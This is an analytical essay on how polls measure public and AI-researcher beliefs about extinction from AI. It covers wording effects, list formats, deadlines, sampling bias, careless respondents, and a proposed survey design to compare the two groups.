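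When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction in April 2023, AI came fifth by concern and seventh by likelihood. The gap was much wider between two polls in the autumn of 2026. In Quinnipiac's, 73% said they were concerned AI could threaten human survival, while 33% told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. Some of that gap must come from dread, but the polls also differed in their samples, dates and the outcome they described.

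Some changes of wording make little difference. In April 2023 YouGov asked three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 58% with no background information, 61% when the question mentioned the technology leaders who had called for a pause, and 60% when it gave both sides. People may find it easier to answer consistently about a concrete policy than about the end of the world.

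### AI and "a technology"

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 American adults how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% said they were very or somewhat concerned. In June 2025, 43% had said the same about AI.

AI is a technology, so anybody who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will. The two-point difference is within the margin of error, but 41% is still surprisingly low, because nuclear weapons are a technology too. In April 2023, 66% of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons or nuclear war ending humanity. If people took the 2026 question literally and hadn't changed their minds, the figure should have been at least 66%.

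The rest of the questionnaire may explain some of this. It was about smartphones, social media, sleep and attention spans, so respondents were probably thinking of gadgets rather than weapons. Estimates also depend on whether the question names the danger. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in the 1990s that people tend to rate an event as more likely when the description spells out the ways it could happen. The AI researchers' answers fit this pattern, with a median of 10% when the question mentioned loss of control and 5% when it asked about AI advances in general.

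Details can have the opposite effect if they come with probabilities. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, examine a finding that people rate an outcome as less likely once they learn the probability of each path to it. They reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group who gave extremely low answers. A pollster who broke extinction into a series of steps might therefore get lower answers, but should check whether most people lowered theirs or only a few did.

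### What counts as a "moderate" risk?

In Politico's September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 37% who called it significant or almost certain. In the newest survey of AI researchers, 51% put the risk of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. Which group is more worried depends on what "moderate" means. If it means at least 10%, then 63% of the public are at or above that level, a larger share than among researchers. If it means something like 3%, only 37% of the public are, and the researchers are more worried.

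Expressions of probability such as "likely" have no fixed numerical meaning. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely* (2022) describes an early study by Kent, in which 23 intelligence officers assigned different numbers to the expressions common in their own reports. It also cites Doupnik and Richter, who found that German accountants took such expressions in accounting standards to mean lower probabilities than American accountants did. Comparisons between countries are therefore doubtful even when the translation is good. A pollster could avoid this problem by asking some respondents for a number as well.

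### Lists and the number of choices

Several organisations asked Americans about AI and extinction within a few weeks of each other in April 2023, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain why their results differed.

| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? (YouGov) | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| List three events that could cause human extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 12% named AI |
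| Which one of these is the most likely cause of extinction? (Rethink Priorities) | 4% chose AI |

A list reminds people of dangers they wouldn't have thought of, and this seems to matter most when they can rate each danger separately. AI researchers respond the same way. Far more of them expressed concern about AI with badly chosen goals when AI Impacts listed it than brought up existential risk unprompted.

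Reminding people of AI by listing it has less effect when they have to choose from the list. In Britain, 9% named AI when they could type any three causes of extinction. In the Western countries where YouGov offered a list and let people pick up to three, between 9% and 16% picked robots or AI. These surveys took place at different times, but they suggest that the number of causes people can pick matters more than whether they see a list. That would also explain why a smaller share chose AI from Rethink Priorities' list, which allowed one choice, than named it in the Observatory's open question, which allowed three.

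### Deadlines and outcomes

A risk can't be smaller over all of time than over the next 100 years, and the size of the difference should indicate when people expect the danger. But in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate was only slightly lower with a 100-year limit than with no deadline, and the median was the same. Researchers may think nearly all the risk falls within those 100 years, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline because each of them saw only one. In the tournament, where participants made forecasts for several dates, the experts' median rose from 0.02% for 2030 to 3% for 2100.

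Changing both the deadline and the outcome nearly removed one of the largest disagreements on record. In the institute's later debate, the 11 sceptics initially put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the 11 worried participants put it at 25%. For the wider set of harms within 1,000 years, the two groups gave 30% and 40%. They also agreed about the technology, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Because the institute changed the deadline and the outcome together, we can't tell which change narrowed the gap more.

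The estimates may also depend on how forecasters interpret "extinction". The tournament asked about the death of 10% of humanity and about extinction, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000, but about nothing in between. Vasco Grilo, who commented on the institute's plans, suspects that many forecasters answered the extinction question with a loss of 99% or 99.99% in mind. A loss of 99.99% would leave 800,000 people, 160 times the tournament's threshold. He proposed asking about several levels in between to show how quickly the estimates fall as the number of survivors shrinks.

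### Who answers, and how carefully

YouGov polls people who have signed up to take surveys. It weights the results by age, education, past votes and other traits, but not by interest in technology, and people who never go online can't join such a panel. In 2023, Americans who never used AI tools were much less concerned about extinction than frequent users, so an online panel could well overstate concern. Something similar seems to have happened with gambling in Britain, where Patrick Sturgis and Jouni Kuha reported in 2022 that online surveys found considerably more problem gamblers than in-person interviews did.

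Careless respondents are a particular problem when a poll measures rare beliefs. In a poll of 1,000 people with five possible answers, 50 people clicking at random would choose each answer about ten times. If 1% of the other 950 hold some belief, that is 9 or 10 people, and the random clicks double the result to about 2%. If half of the other 950 hold the belief, the random clicks only lower the result from 50% to 48.5%.

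Random clicking can't account for the 17% in Politico's poll who thought destruction almost certain. With five possible answers, 85% of respondents would have had to click at random to produce that figure, so most of the people who gave this answer probably chose it for a reason. Random clicking could matter more for differences between age groups. In 2024 Pew Research Center reported that 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in survey claimed to have a licence to operate a type of nuclear submarine, when the true share is practically zero. Young Americans also report more fear of extinction from AI, and some of that difference may come from people who click at random.

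Numerical estimates are even more fragile if the pollster reports the mean rather than the median. Suppose that in a survey of 912 people, 911 answer 1 in 30 million and one answers 1 in 2. The median is 1 in 30 million, but the mean is about 1 in 1,800. Almost all of that mean comes from one person, who may have misread the question.

### A survey that could measure the gap

Nobody has yet asked random samples of the public and of AI researchers for the same probability, in the same format and at the same time. A fair survey would question both groups within the same few weeks, so that a new incident or resignation could not affect only one group's answers. It would define the outcome and the deadline precisely, for example "AI causes the death of all human beings before the year 2100". A separate question would cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Superforecasters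 could answer too, although there are too few of them for a large sample.

Within each group, a random half would answer in percentages and the other half in "1 in X", and both halves would see the same examples or none. If the public gave higher estimates than researchers in one format and lower ones in the other, we could not tell which group is more afraid without knowing which format to trust. A few questions about known risks, such as lightning, would help with that and also show who was answering at random. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two shares is about six percentage points, so the survey could detect a ten-point gap.

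A survey should also include some comparisons. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) notes that judgements about which of two things is greater can be more stable than absolute ones. Respondents could say whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than rolling a six, than a given American dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100 over a lifetime), and than that same person being killed by lightning. Their answers would place each estimate within a range without requiring a number, and the ranges could be compared across groups.

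Surveys need to ask about speed in a separate question, and to ask everyone, including people who think the risk is tiny. The question could read, "If AI did cause human extinction, how long would it take from the first deaths to the last?", with answers from days to decades. Two people who both say 5% might have different events in mind, one lasting an afternoon and the other most of a century.
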